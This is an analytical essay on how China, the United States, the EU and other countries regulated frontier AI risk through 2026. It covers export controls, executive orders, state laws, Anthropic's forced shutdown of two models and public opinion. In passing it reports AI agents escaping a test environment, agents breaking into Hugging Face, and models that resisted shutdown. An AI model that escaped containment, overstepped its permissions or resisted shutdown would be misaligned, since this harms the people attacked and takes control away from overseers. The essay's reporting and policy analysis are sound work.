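China's commerce and science ministries proposed on 16 October 2026 to add 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export freely. More than half involve AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export a large model's weights, source code or training methods if the model passed any one of three thresholds:

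- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures, such as performance, usage or safety.

No released Chinese model had passed the first threshold by late October. The largest had used about a fifth of that amount of computing power, largely because Chinese companies are short of it. Four models had passed the second threshold. The third is so vague that officials could apply it to almost any leading model. The ministries are still considering comments on the draft, but companies must already register exports of the listed technologies.

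The commerce ministry presented the proposal as a safety measure. A spokesperson said it would prevent misuse and help keep AI under human control, and mentioned the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The draft's outright ban on exporting AI tools that can attack such infrastructure or government networks fits that explanation well.

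A safety motive explains the draft's export licences for frontier models less well. A model that is too dangerous to export is also dangerous in China, yet the draft doesn't restrict training or using one at home. It exempts open-source technology that is already public, and promises automatic licences for some other exports that involve open-source AI. ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to rush out large models before the rule is final. Officials who mainly wanted to keep dangerous weights away from criminals would be unlikely to want that. ChinaTalk classes these licences mainly as protection for Chinese companies' intellectual property.

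Like the American chip controls, then, most of the draft would hold back foreigners without slowing the country's own progress towards more capable models.

### What officials and companies have held back

China enforces its content rules strictly, as the 960,000 deleted items and the six-month delay of Baidu's chatbot show. It has also stopped at least one large AI deal. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI-agent start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese officials had the purchase reversed. They did so to keep Chinese technology out of foreign ownership, not to protect the public from it.

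In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court ruled that people who suffer injury or loss because of an AI system can hold its makers and sellers liable, according to Sacks. This gives companies a financial reason to avoid ordinary accidents, but much less reason to avoid a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage.

The best evidence that Chinese developers have given up a dangerous capability comes from November 2026. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent removed some hacking functions from its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched its latest Qwen model without publishing the weights. These limits have little to do with censoring speech, and are roughly what one would expect if a ruling party fears anything it can't control.

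However, the companies also had commercial reasons. The draft export ban had come out the month before, so a developer had to weaken its model's hacking skills to be sure of keeping foreign customers. Tencent may therefore have given up a capability to sell more. Alibaba's decision is even harder to interpret, because large models are expensive to train and a company can earn more from one that people can't download for free. Even if a developer removes a skill from the public version of a model, the developer or the state may still have a stronger version.

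By then, American companies had been limiting access to their best hacking models for months, though no export ban had prompted them to. The Chinese companies were following a practice already common in a democracy.

Less is known about what Chinese laboratories test before release. Z.AI reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model, and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems, before it published the weights in August. Chinese standards allow developers to hire outside assessors, but China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that Chinese testing for frontier risks lagged behind American testing. Testers outside China still find some of the problems. Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in Britain in August 2026, although it did not then attack any websites.

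None of these steps limited the size of the models that Chinese companies may train. Alibaba announced in September that it would build models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, at least two and a half times the size at which the proposed export licences begin. Officials are not widely known to have ever halted a training run because they thought the model was dangerous, but they could have done so privately. That possibility makes it harder for outsiders to judge China's caution and for Beijing to get any credit it wants for being careful.

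### AI Plus and open models

While regulators were writing these documents, the government was also pressing the whole country to use AI. Its AI Plus programme aims to spread the technology through the economy, society and the state, partly to cope with falling prices and an ageing population. The May guidelines on agents combine the two policies. They contain the passages on loss of control, but City News Service reports that they also set a target of 70% adoption across major industries by 2027 and approve 19 uses that officials will encourage. A company that follows them will use more agents, with somewhat better safeguards. Beijing has also rejected a general slowdown.

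The safeguards can still be real, because a government can want both more AI and better protection against its risks. Xi said in Shanghai that the "fine steed of AI" should gallop with both speed and stability. The 70% target suggests that officials don't expect speed and safety to conflict much. Sheehan and Singer concluded in 2025 that Beijing gave more weight to development than to risk, in both rhetoric and practice.

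The conflict is sharpest in China's support for open models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and anyone can strip out the safety training. Kendra Schaefer, a researcher at the consultancy Trivium China, notes in DigiChina's collection that these risks grow as models become more powerful. But she took Xi's speech to mean that China was not ready to give up open source, because free Chinese models are a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. She expected stricter testing before release.

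Chinese developers reply that openness also helps defenders, and they have some evidence. Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, used an earlier version of Z.AI's model to analyse an attack by OpenAI's agents in July, after more restricted American models proved less useful. The argument is fair for hacking, where defenders can repair a weakness once they know of it, but less convincing for biological weapons, against which people have no quick defence.

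### The safety association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in 2025, is the nearest thing China has to a national AI safety institute. MIRI lists three prominent scientists, Xue Lan, Yi Zeng and Andrew Yao, among CnAISDA's leaders, and all three have expressed concern that superhuman AI could be deadly. Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Yi Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might one day cause human extinction.

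Scott Singer and two co-authors, writing for Carnegie in June 2025, doubted that the association had much influence inside China. Its clearest role was to represent the country in discussions abroad. Sheehan had suggested watching for a public institute that would test frontier models. The association shows that well-connected Chinese scientists take extreme risks seriously, and that the government is willing to let them say so to foreigners. It is much weaker evidence that anyone would delay a model on their advice.

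### Growing concern, or censorship and diplomacy?

Experts disagree about why the government has taken these steps. Some think it is becoming seriously concerned about catastrophe. They can cite a fairly steady progression from a scenario in a technical document in 2024, to a more detailed one in 2025, to a warning from Xi and a mandatory agent standard in preparation in 2026. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, an AI safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. Sheehan and Singer are more guarded. They think Beijing may be starting to take seriously what had been mostly symbolic talk.

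MIRI's memo makes the most hopeful case, but also the weakest. It collects statements that favour cooperation on AI and omits those that favour speed, so it can't show how the Chinese government weighs one against the other. It quotes Xi's speech but leaves out his praise for AI Plus and his call to seize a historic opportunity. It also puts the views of academics such as Yi Zeng next to those of the country's leaders, although scholars' opinions are not government policy, even if scholars brief the Politburo.

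The rival view is that China uses the language of safety for censorship at home and diplomacy abroad. The binding rules are the best support for this view. An article in September by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, also supports it by calling AI-driven "cognitive warfare" a direct threat to China's political and ideological security. The diplomatic motive was plain in Shanghai, where Xi celebrated a new World AI Cooperation Organisation with 29 member countries. If China wants to lead the organisation, it has good reason to sound responsible. The Straits Times' *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* treats his speech mainly as a challenge to American influence over the rules for AI.

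A wish to impress foreign leaders explains China's speeches better than its technical work. OhmyNews found that version 3.0 of the framework includes an instruction to withdraw an agent's credentials when a company retires it, and few foreign leaders will admire China for that kind of detail. Officials also seem to have real incidents in mind, since they write about models that resisted shutdown and escaped from tests.

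Sacks thinks both accounts are partly true. Party control is central to Chinese regulation, but other parts of the regulation come close to Western priorities, and she objects to Americans who use China's censorship as an excuse to block safeguards at home. The evidence mostly supports her. It also fits Shih's theory that the party wants controls in place before it goes all out on AI, though the controls on catastrophic risk have mostly not been put into practice.

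Chinese officials began to say more about the safety of AI models themselves as Chinese models approached the frontier, according to Xiaomeng Lu, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group. Lu recalls in the DigiChina collection that officials treated it as a distant problem when Chinese models lagged well behind. If Beijing had raised the alarm only to hold back a leader it couldn't catch, one would expect it to have said more when it was further behind. Lu isn't certain that the concern is sincere, because a country with competitive models has more to gain from reassuring foreign customers. But a government might also start to worry about a danger once its own companies can cause it.

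The mandatory standard for agents should provide better evidence of how cautious the government is than any of these speeches. If the final text makes companies prove that an agent won't exceed its permissions or resist being switched off, some popular products will probably fail at first. Regulators would then have to choose between enforcing the standard and meeting their target of 70% adoption by 2027.

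## What has the United States government done about AI risk?

For about fifteen months, a federal order required American developers to tell the government about their most capable models. Donald Trump repealed the order on the day he took office in January 2025, and most federal policy since then has been voluntary. The main exception came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off foreign users' access to its two most capable models. The Chinese government has taken no comparable public step over a model's dangerous abilities. Most of the binding American rules for frontier developers now come from the states.

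In speeches, the American government sounds less worried about AI than the Chinese one, though Trump's speeches don't reliably predict what his officials do. Xi has warned of losing control of AI. Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he has often rejected international rules because they might hold America back in its race with China.

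| Measure | Must developers obey it? | What developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order (October 2023) | Yes, until January 2025 | Report training plans, security and test results |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | No | Nothing, since its tasks are for federal agencies |
| Testing by CAISI | No | Let government staff test models before release |
| California's frontier AI law (2025) | Yes, since January 2026 | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
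| Trump's order on frontier models (June 2026) | No | Give the government early access |
| Export directive to Anthropic (June 2026) | Yes, for less than three weeks | Get a licence before giving foreigners access |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | No | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight |
| New York's frontier AI law (2025) | Yes, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California, with faster reports |

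### A duty to report

Joe Biden signed his order on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register (2023) printed it two days later. It rested on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Any company that was training or planning a very capable general-purpose model had to tell the government:

- what it was training, and how it protected the work from theft
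- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
- how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model cause harm.

Until the government issued guidance on red-team tests, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run for certain dangers, including a model making biological weapons easier to obtain, finding and exploiting software flaws, or copying itself.

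The duty to report began at 10²⁶ training calculations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical speed of 10²⁰ calculations a second, fast enough to reach 10²⁶ in just under 12 days. The government would therefore have known who could train such a model quickly, as well as who reported doing so.

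Biden's order was binding and addressed catastrophic risk, and unlike China's generative AI measures, it covered models that the public couldn't yet use. But it only required companies to report. If tests showed that a model could help someone make a pathogen, the developer had to tell the Commerce Department but could still release the model. The department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 and never finished them, so there is little enforcement to judge.

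### Repeal

Biden had acted on AI risk by executive order and Congress had passed no law on it, so Trump could revoke the order without Congress. He later wrote in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that he had revoked an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. The law firm Paul Hastings counts more than 90 federal actions in it, under the headings of innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The main tasks included no new safety duty for developers. Agencies were to find federal rules that hindered AI, for example, and to encourage open-weight models. The plan also included research on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. That research could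 make AI safer, but the plan does not call for companies to wait for the results.

The Commerce Department kept Biden's AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), developers still let its staff test models before release, under the kind of voluntary agreement that began under Biden. The firm says the tests focus on hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Dropping the word "safety" therefore mattered less than ending the duty to report, because without that duty a developer can decline to take part.

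### Attempts to override state laws

With no federal rules in place, states wrote their own, and the Trump administration and its allies in Congress tried to stop them. In the summer of 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. A December 2025 order set up a team of government lawyers to challenge these laws in court and directed officials to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws conflicted with federal policy (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement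 that federal regulation could displace a law like Colorado's. None of these was a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to erase state law.

Federal pressure can stop or weaken state AI laws even without that power. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It would also have let whistleblowers sue developers that punished them. The White House called the bill "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's majority leader, and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In Colorado, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a law on algorithmic discrimination,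 and the Justice Department joined the case, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one before any court ruled.

Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, said at a debate that the real question was whether to have a "harmonized national approach", as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He has a point about companies that face fifty sets of requirements. But a strict federal rule would also have solved that problem, and the administration offered a light one, which suggests that it objected to more than the patchwork of state laws.

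### Shutting off two models

By the spring of 2026, some models were good enough at hacking to worry the Trump administration. Trump planned to sign an order about them on 21 May, but postponed it after calls from David Sacks and other people in the industry. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the postponed order as broader than the one Trump signed on 2 June, while *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the two nearly identical. It is therefore unclear whether the industry weakened the order or mostly just delayed it by twelve days.

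The order set up a procedure, which the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lays out:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking and cyber agency, uses secret tests to decide whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it lets other trusted partners use the model.
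3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of banks or power grids, for example, can find their own weaknesses first.

Every step is optional for developers, and Trump included a clause that rules out using the order to create a compulsory licence for new models. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, still thinks the order matters because it builds institutions for reviewing models. A later president or Congress could use those institutions to make the review compulsory.

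Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement in another way. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter that forbade it to give any foreigner access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5 without a licence. Mythos 5 has strong hacking skills, and Fable 5 is a version with safeguards meant to stop the public from using those skills. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

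The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026), but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the department had sent it. Officials told Anthropic that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had revealed only minor flaws, which other companies' models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair legal process.

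On 26 June, the department exempted some trusted organisations from the ban on Mythos 5, and four days later it lifted all the restrictions. By then Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

The US government, while leading the race, had just caused the withdrawal of two of the country's best models. Giving up capability is the strongest of the four grades of evidence, but it is less clear whether the government acted out of caution. The letter barred only foreigners, although an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. In that respect it resembles China's draft export controls, which don't restrict the use of powerful models at home. The government was also in a feud with Anthropic. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after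 a dispute over military contracts. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy for Trump, said he couldn't tell whether the letter was an attack on one company or extreme hawkishness (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

The government's request to another company suggests that at least some of the concern was real, since it would have had no reason to make that request if it only wanted to punish Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that this second developer released its new models on 26 June to a small group of partners first, because the government had asked it to.

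This episode also weakens the claim that authoritarian governments can stop companies faster than democratic ones. The US government acted in one evening, without going to court. The Commerce Department relied on a reading of export law that Mayer Brown's lawyers call unprecedented, because the department had previously held that using software over the internet was not an export. The difference from China came afterward, when Anthropic publicly disputed the decision and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. These freedoms protect companies from arbitrary orders, but they would also protect a company whose model really was dangerous.

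Developers may have learned from the letter to say less. Anthropic had held Mythos back from general release because it judged the model too dangerous. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". After seeing what happened to Anthropic that weekend in June, American companies have some of the same reasons as Chinese ones to hide problems from officials.

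### After the agents escaped

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and more incidents followed, including the one at the Australian government portal. Voters increasingly pressed lawmakers to slow AI down, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

The president's main answer was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and executives of six companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, signed on 29 September (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Superintelligence" normally means AI far beyond human ability, but Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, and ordered agencies the same day to use it where the law allowed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes what the companies promised:

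- to monitor what their models can do during training and use, and to keep them from hacking other systems in unintended ways
- to have an internal team check that these controls work
- to have an outside auditor check them too
- to have an independent committee of the board oversee the controls and see that the company fixes any problems.

The promise about unintended hacking responds directly to the summer's incidents. But the accord is not a law, and Trump called it "morally binding". No official appoints the auditors and no common test exists, so a company can choose its own auditor and audit method. As evidence of caution, the accord is comparable to China's voluntary safety frameworks, but Chinese officials have begun to turn theirs into compulsory standards for agents, and the accord has no such next stage. It may still influence companies, because every signatory has known since June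 that the government can make a company withdraw a model overnight.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, a former Wall Street lawyer who directs national intelligence. The force must both keep America ahead in AI and protect its people, and it has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on risks, opportunities and the federal role (Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026)). It will also examine how companies report AI breaches and what the government could do with its existing powers (STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026)). Less than two years earlier, Trump had repealed a duty to report dangerous test results. That duty would have given officials a way to ask what the agents could do before the attack on Hugging Face, though it might not have prevented the attack.

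Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", because the leading country can deal better with the dangers. This is close to what Abiri calls Regulation Sacrifice. This reasoning makes sense if the main danger is an adversary's AI, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company, at a time when the United States was already ahead.

### States, Congress and the voters

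California's law requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not punish employees who warn of these risks. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. China's rules for chatbots don't cover that risk. New York's law will require incident reports within 72 hours.

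These are binding rules on catastrophic risks from frontier models in general, and neither China nor the current US federal government has any such rules in force. However, they cost developers little. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, while investors recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion. The law requires companies to disclose dangers, but it does not let officials keep a model off the market and leaves others to act on what is disclosed.

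Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would have blocked some state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state legislators objected to blocking state laws. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from adding requirements for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports.

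Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters told NBC's exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice. On 19 November, Trahan published a new outline of the bill, which would leave stricter state laws in force. Incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies, among many other targets.

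### Have the checks worked?

People who expect democracies to correct their mistakes can find much support in this record. The public learned of the agent incidents within months, in some cases because the companies reported them. Voters cared, and a bill that would have weakened state rules changed after they voted. Fiefia, whose bill the White House had helped defeat, beat a sitting senator in June with 69.5% of the vote and plans to reintroduce the bill.

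The correction was incomplete at the start of December, as Congress had passed no binding rule in response to the incidents. California and New York wrote their laws in 2025, so those can't count as lessons from 2026. The original FRONTIER Act can't either, because its first draft came out in June. Five months is too short to conclude that nothing will come of the incidents, but a legislature can easily take longer to agree on a law than a developer takes to build its next model.

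The checks and balances that kept Trump from abolishing state AI laws may make it just as hard for his opponents to replace them with a strong national law. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a safety law, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted. That is 11 more senators and up to 31 more representatives than the Democrats will have.

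### The president, the party or the constitution

Biden and Trump governed under the same constitution, so regime type can't by itself explain why one required reports from developers and the other ended the requirement. V-Dem has lowered its score for the United States, but that explains little of the change, because Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day, before most of the decline. The change of president is the simplest explanation. Party also explains some of it, but Republican senators voted almost unanimously against the ban on state AI laws, and a Republican wrote the Utah bill.

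Who is president explains only part of the record. Trump rejected most safety rules in 2025 but restricted two frontier models in 2026. Mondaq (2026) calls his June order a notable departure and attributes it to the arrival of new frontier models. Over roughly the same months, Chinese officials moved towards compulsory rules for agents, also without a change of leader. The most likely reason two such different governments became more worried at about the same time is that both face AI that can hack.

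Regime type may matter more for how long caution lasts. Defenders of the American system argue that it protects cautious policies when leaders change their minds. Trump tried to get rid of state AI laws through Congress, the courts, the budget and a federal agency, but California's is still in force. If Xi lost interest in AI risk, no Chinese province could keep a strict rule against his wishes, and no newspaper could campaign for one. American developers therefore have to expect some rules to outlast any president who dislikes them.

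Colorado and Utah show that states can back down before a court requires it. The larger problem is that the most durable American rules are also the mildest. States have preserved requirements to publish plans and report accidents. The only federal action that took a frontier model away from its users was an official's letter. Its legal basis was disputed, and the same department withdrew it 18 days later.

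## Does the pattern hold in other countries, and do their publics differ?

Caution about AI varies among democracies and among authoritarian states, which suggests that the form of government does not largely determine it. The European Union has some of the world's strictest rules for frontier models, while Japan's AI law has no penalties. The Gulf monarchies and Russia show little of the fear of losing control that Shih attributes to Beijing.

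### Europe's rules for the most advanced models

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, including American and Chinese ones. It places extra duties on developers of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is one of these if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. Developers must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, when they know they are building such a model. They must also assess and reduce its "systemic risks", the Act's term for harm on a very large scale. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply, and includes loss of control among these risks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

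These duties began in August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not punish anyone who ignored them. On 2 August 2026 its AI Office gained the power to enforce them. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office can now:

- demand information, and access to a model in order to test it
- order a developer to reduce a risk
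- fine the developer
- have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, far more than California could fine it for a single violation. The power to withdraw a model may matter even more. The AI Act itself gives European officials this power, whereas American officials relied on a disputed reading of export law when they forced Anthropic's models offline.

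The AI Office doesn't plan to use its formal powers often. It prefers to begin with private "technical compliance dialogues" and to use those powers only if the dialogues fail. A developer may therefore make its model safer without the public learning that there was a problem. Chinese regulators also bargain quietly with companies, and the practice makes enforcement hard to judge in democracies as well as in China.

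The EU has also relaxed part of the Act. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). "High-risk" here means sensitive uses, such as choosing whom to hire, rather than the danger of catastrophe. The delay eased the burden on companies that use AI to make decisions about individuals but left the duties for frontier models in place.

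Those duties cost Europe less than they would cost the United States or China, because most of the companies that must obey them are foreign. France shows how a government's attitude can change when it has a domestic company to protect. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how France proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, then about 18 months later, in late 2023, joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In the meantime, ChatGPT had appeared and Mistral, a new French developer, had raised €105 million. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, a former French digital minister, warned that the Act could kill the company. France had the same constitution and president throughout, so Mistral's emergence explains the change in position better than regime type does.

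### Are democracies retreating from AI safety?

Kraus cites the French case as part of a broader argument that liberal democracies have turned away from AI safety. His main evidence comes from the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. In 2023 its members drew up a voluntary code of conduct under which developers would test their models for biological threats and for the ability to copy themselves. In 2024 they still discussed risks alongside benefits, and invited Pope Francis, who called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Their 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". It mentioned strain on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out on the technology, but not AI-made bioweapons or even deepfake fraud.

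He finds similar changes elsewhere. The first AI summit, in Britain, concentrated on safety, but the 2025 summit in Paris concentrated on investment. NATO called on its members to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, and to accept some risk in doing so. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI, and Sweden's prime minister asked for a pause in introducing the AI Act.

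Kraus gives Donald Trump much of the responsibility, because allies who depend on the United States are reluctant to annoy him over AI. But he argues that Trump can't be the only cause, since France changed course a year before the 2024 election. Industry lobbying, fear of falling behind and the growing profits from AI also pushed governments in the same direction.

Like any official statement, the G7's is weak evidence of what governments would do in practice. Since every G7 member is a democracy, it also can't show that democracies retreated further than authoritarian states did. China was promoting its AI Plus programme at about the same time, so enthusiasm for growth may have risen everywhere.

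The European record supports Kraus on everyday uses of AI but not on frontier models. The EU retreated on everyday uses when the Commission dropped the liability directive and the Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules. But a year after Kraus wrote, the AI Office received its powers over the most advanced models on schedule, even though the Trump administration had lobbied against the Act. That same summer, Washington also became more willing to restrict frontier models. Kraus wrote before the hacking incidents of 2026, and concern about catastrophic risk may have recovered since then even as concern about ordinary AI products faded.

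### Britain, Japan and South Korea

Britain looked like the most cautious democracy in 2023, when it hosted the first AI safety summit and committed £100 million to what became its AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 it renamed this the AI Security Institute, which said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kraus concedes that some people might see this as little more than rebranding. That view has some merit for catastrophic risk, because the institute still tests frontier models, including Kimi K3, for dangerous abilities.

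But the institute relies on developers' cooperation, and the government has repeatedly delayed the law that might have changed this. Its September 2026 update on AI policy listed no bill on frontier models. So Britain has some of the best information any government has about dangerous models, but little legal power to act on it.

Japan's 2025 law is mainly meant to promote AI. Companies are asked to cooperate with the government but face no fines if they don't. South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, goes further by requiring developers to manage the risks of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised companies at least a year without fines. Kraus quotes commentators who considered the Korean law much friendlier to innovation than the European one.

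The EU and Japan both have elections, courts and a free press, yet the EU can fine an AI developer hundreds of millions of euros and Japan can't fine it at all, so these institutions can't explain the difference. Both also have few frontier developers to protect, so the number of local companies at risk can't fully explain it either. However, the EU had long regulated technology before AI, and its market is large enough for foreign companies to accept strict rules to stay in it.

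### Fast adopters in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates was the first country to appoint a minister of state for AI, in 2017. Zhang writes in Project Syndicate that the minister's main job is to encourage partnerships between business and government and to give companies data to train on. Emirati companies have trained models on anonymised health records from hospitals and data from state-backed industries. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested that the country could serve as a "regulatory sandbox" for the world, a place to try out rules before others adopt them. Zhang objects that a democracy could not copy the Emirati approach.

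In 2023 a state-funded research centre in the Emirates also released a large model, Falcon, for anyone to download free. By some measures it matched or beat models from Meta and Google. A government that feared any AI it did not control would be unlikely to allow this, though Falcon was not powerful enough to make the decision hard.

The country's leaders seem equally relaxed about using AI to govern. In June 2025 Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. Harari thinks a dictator should be terrified of this kind of arrangement. The announcement fits his worry that some rulers will trust AI too much, but counts against the idea that authoritarian rulers generally see the danger. Albania's elected prime minister, Edi Rama, showed similar trust when he appointed an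 AI "minister" for public procurement in September 2025.

Saudi Arabia follows a similar policy. The ethics principles that its AI authority published in 2023 are not binding, and its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, chairs Humain, a state-owned AI company launched in May 2025. A ruler who controls the leading AI company has less reason to fear that its managers will use AI against him, but he is still vulnerable to a model that its operators can't control.

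### Russia's fear of foreign AI

Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He also said that AI brought threats that were hard to predict, and that he didn't want anyone to monopolize it. At a Moscow conference in November 2023, he called the dominance of foreign AI in Russia unacceptable and dangerous, and complained that Western models ignored or "cancelled" Russian culture.

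This is a fear of losing control to foreigners, not to machines. His answer was that Russia should build more of its own AI. The country's rules also favor development. A 2020 law lets companies test new technologies, including AI, under exemptions from ordinary regulations, and the AI ethics code that large Russian companies signed in 2021 is voluntary. Russia has no frontier AI developer, so it has not had to decide whether to hold back a dangerous model.

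Shih's argument was about the Chinese Communist Party, and these cases suggest that it doesn't extend easily to other authoritarian states. If Beijing's caution is real, it may come from the habits of a party that places its own people inside companies and public bodies, or from having companies that can build dangerous models. The Gulf states and Russia lack both, so comparing them with China can't show which matters more.

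### What people tell pollsters

Governments may be cautious because their citizens are. The widest recent survey, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Its questions included how AI's benefits compared with its risks and whether existing laws and safeguards were adequate. For *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), Pew asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States and put this question to 5,023 Americans. It did not survey China, the Gulf states or Russia.

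| Country | Benefits outweigh risks (Melbourne and KPMG) | Safeguards are adequate (Melbourne and KPMG) | More concerned than excited (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 69% | 69% | Not surveyed |
| Saudi Arabia | 55% | 68% | Not surveyed |
| United Arab Emirates | 53% | 68% | Not surveyed |
| Nigeria | 74% | 70% | 24% |
| India | 55% | 73% | 19% |
| South Korea | 49% | 37% | 16% |
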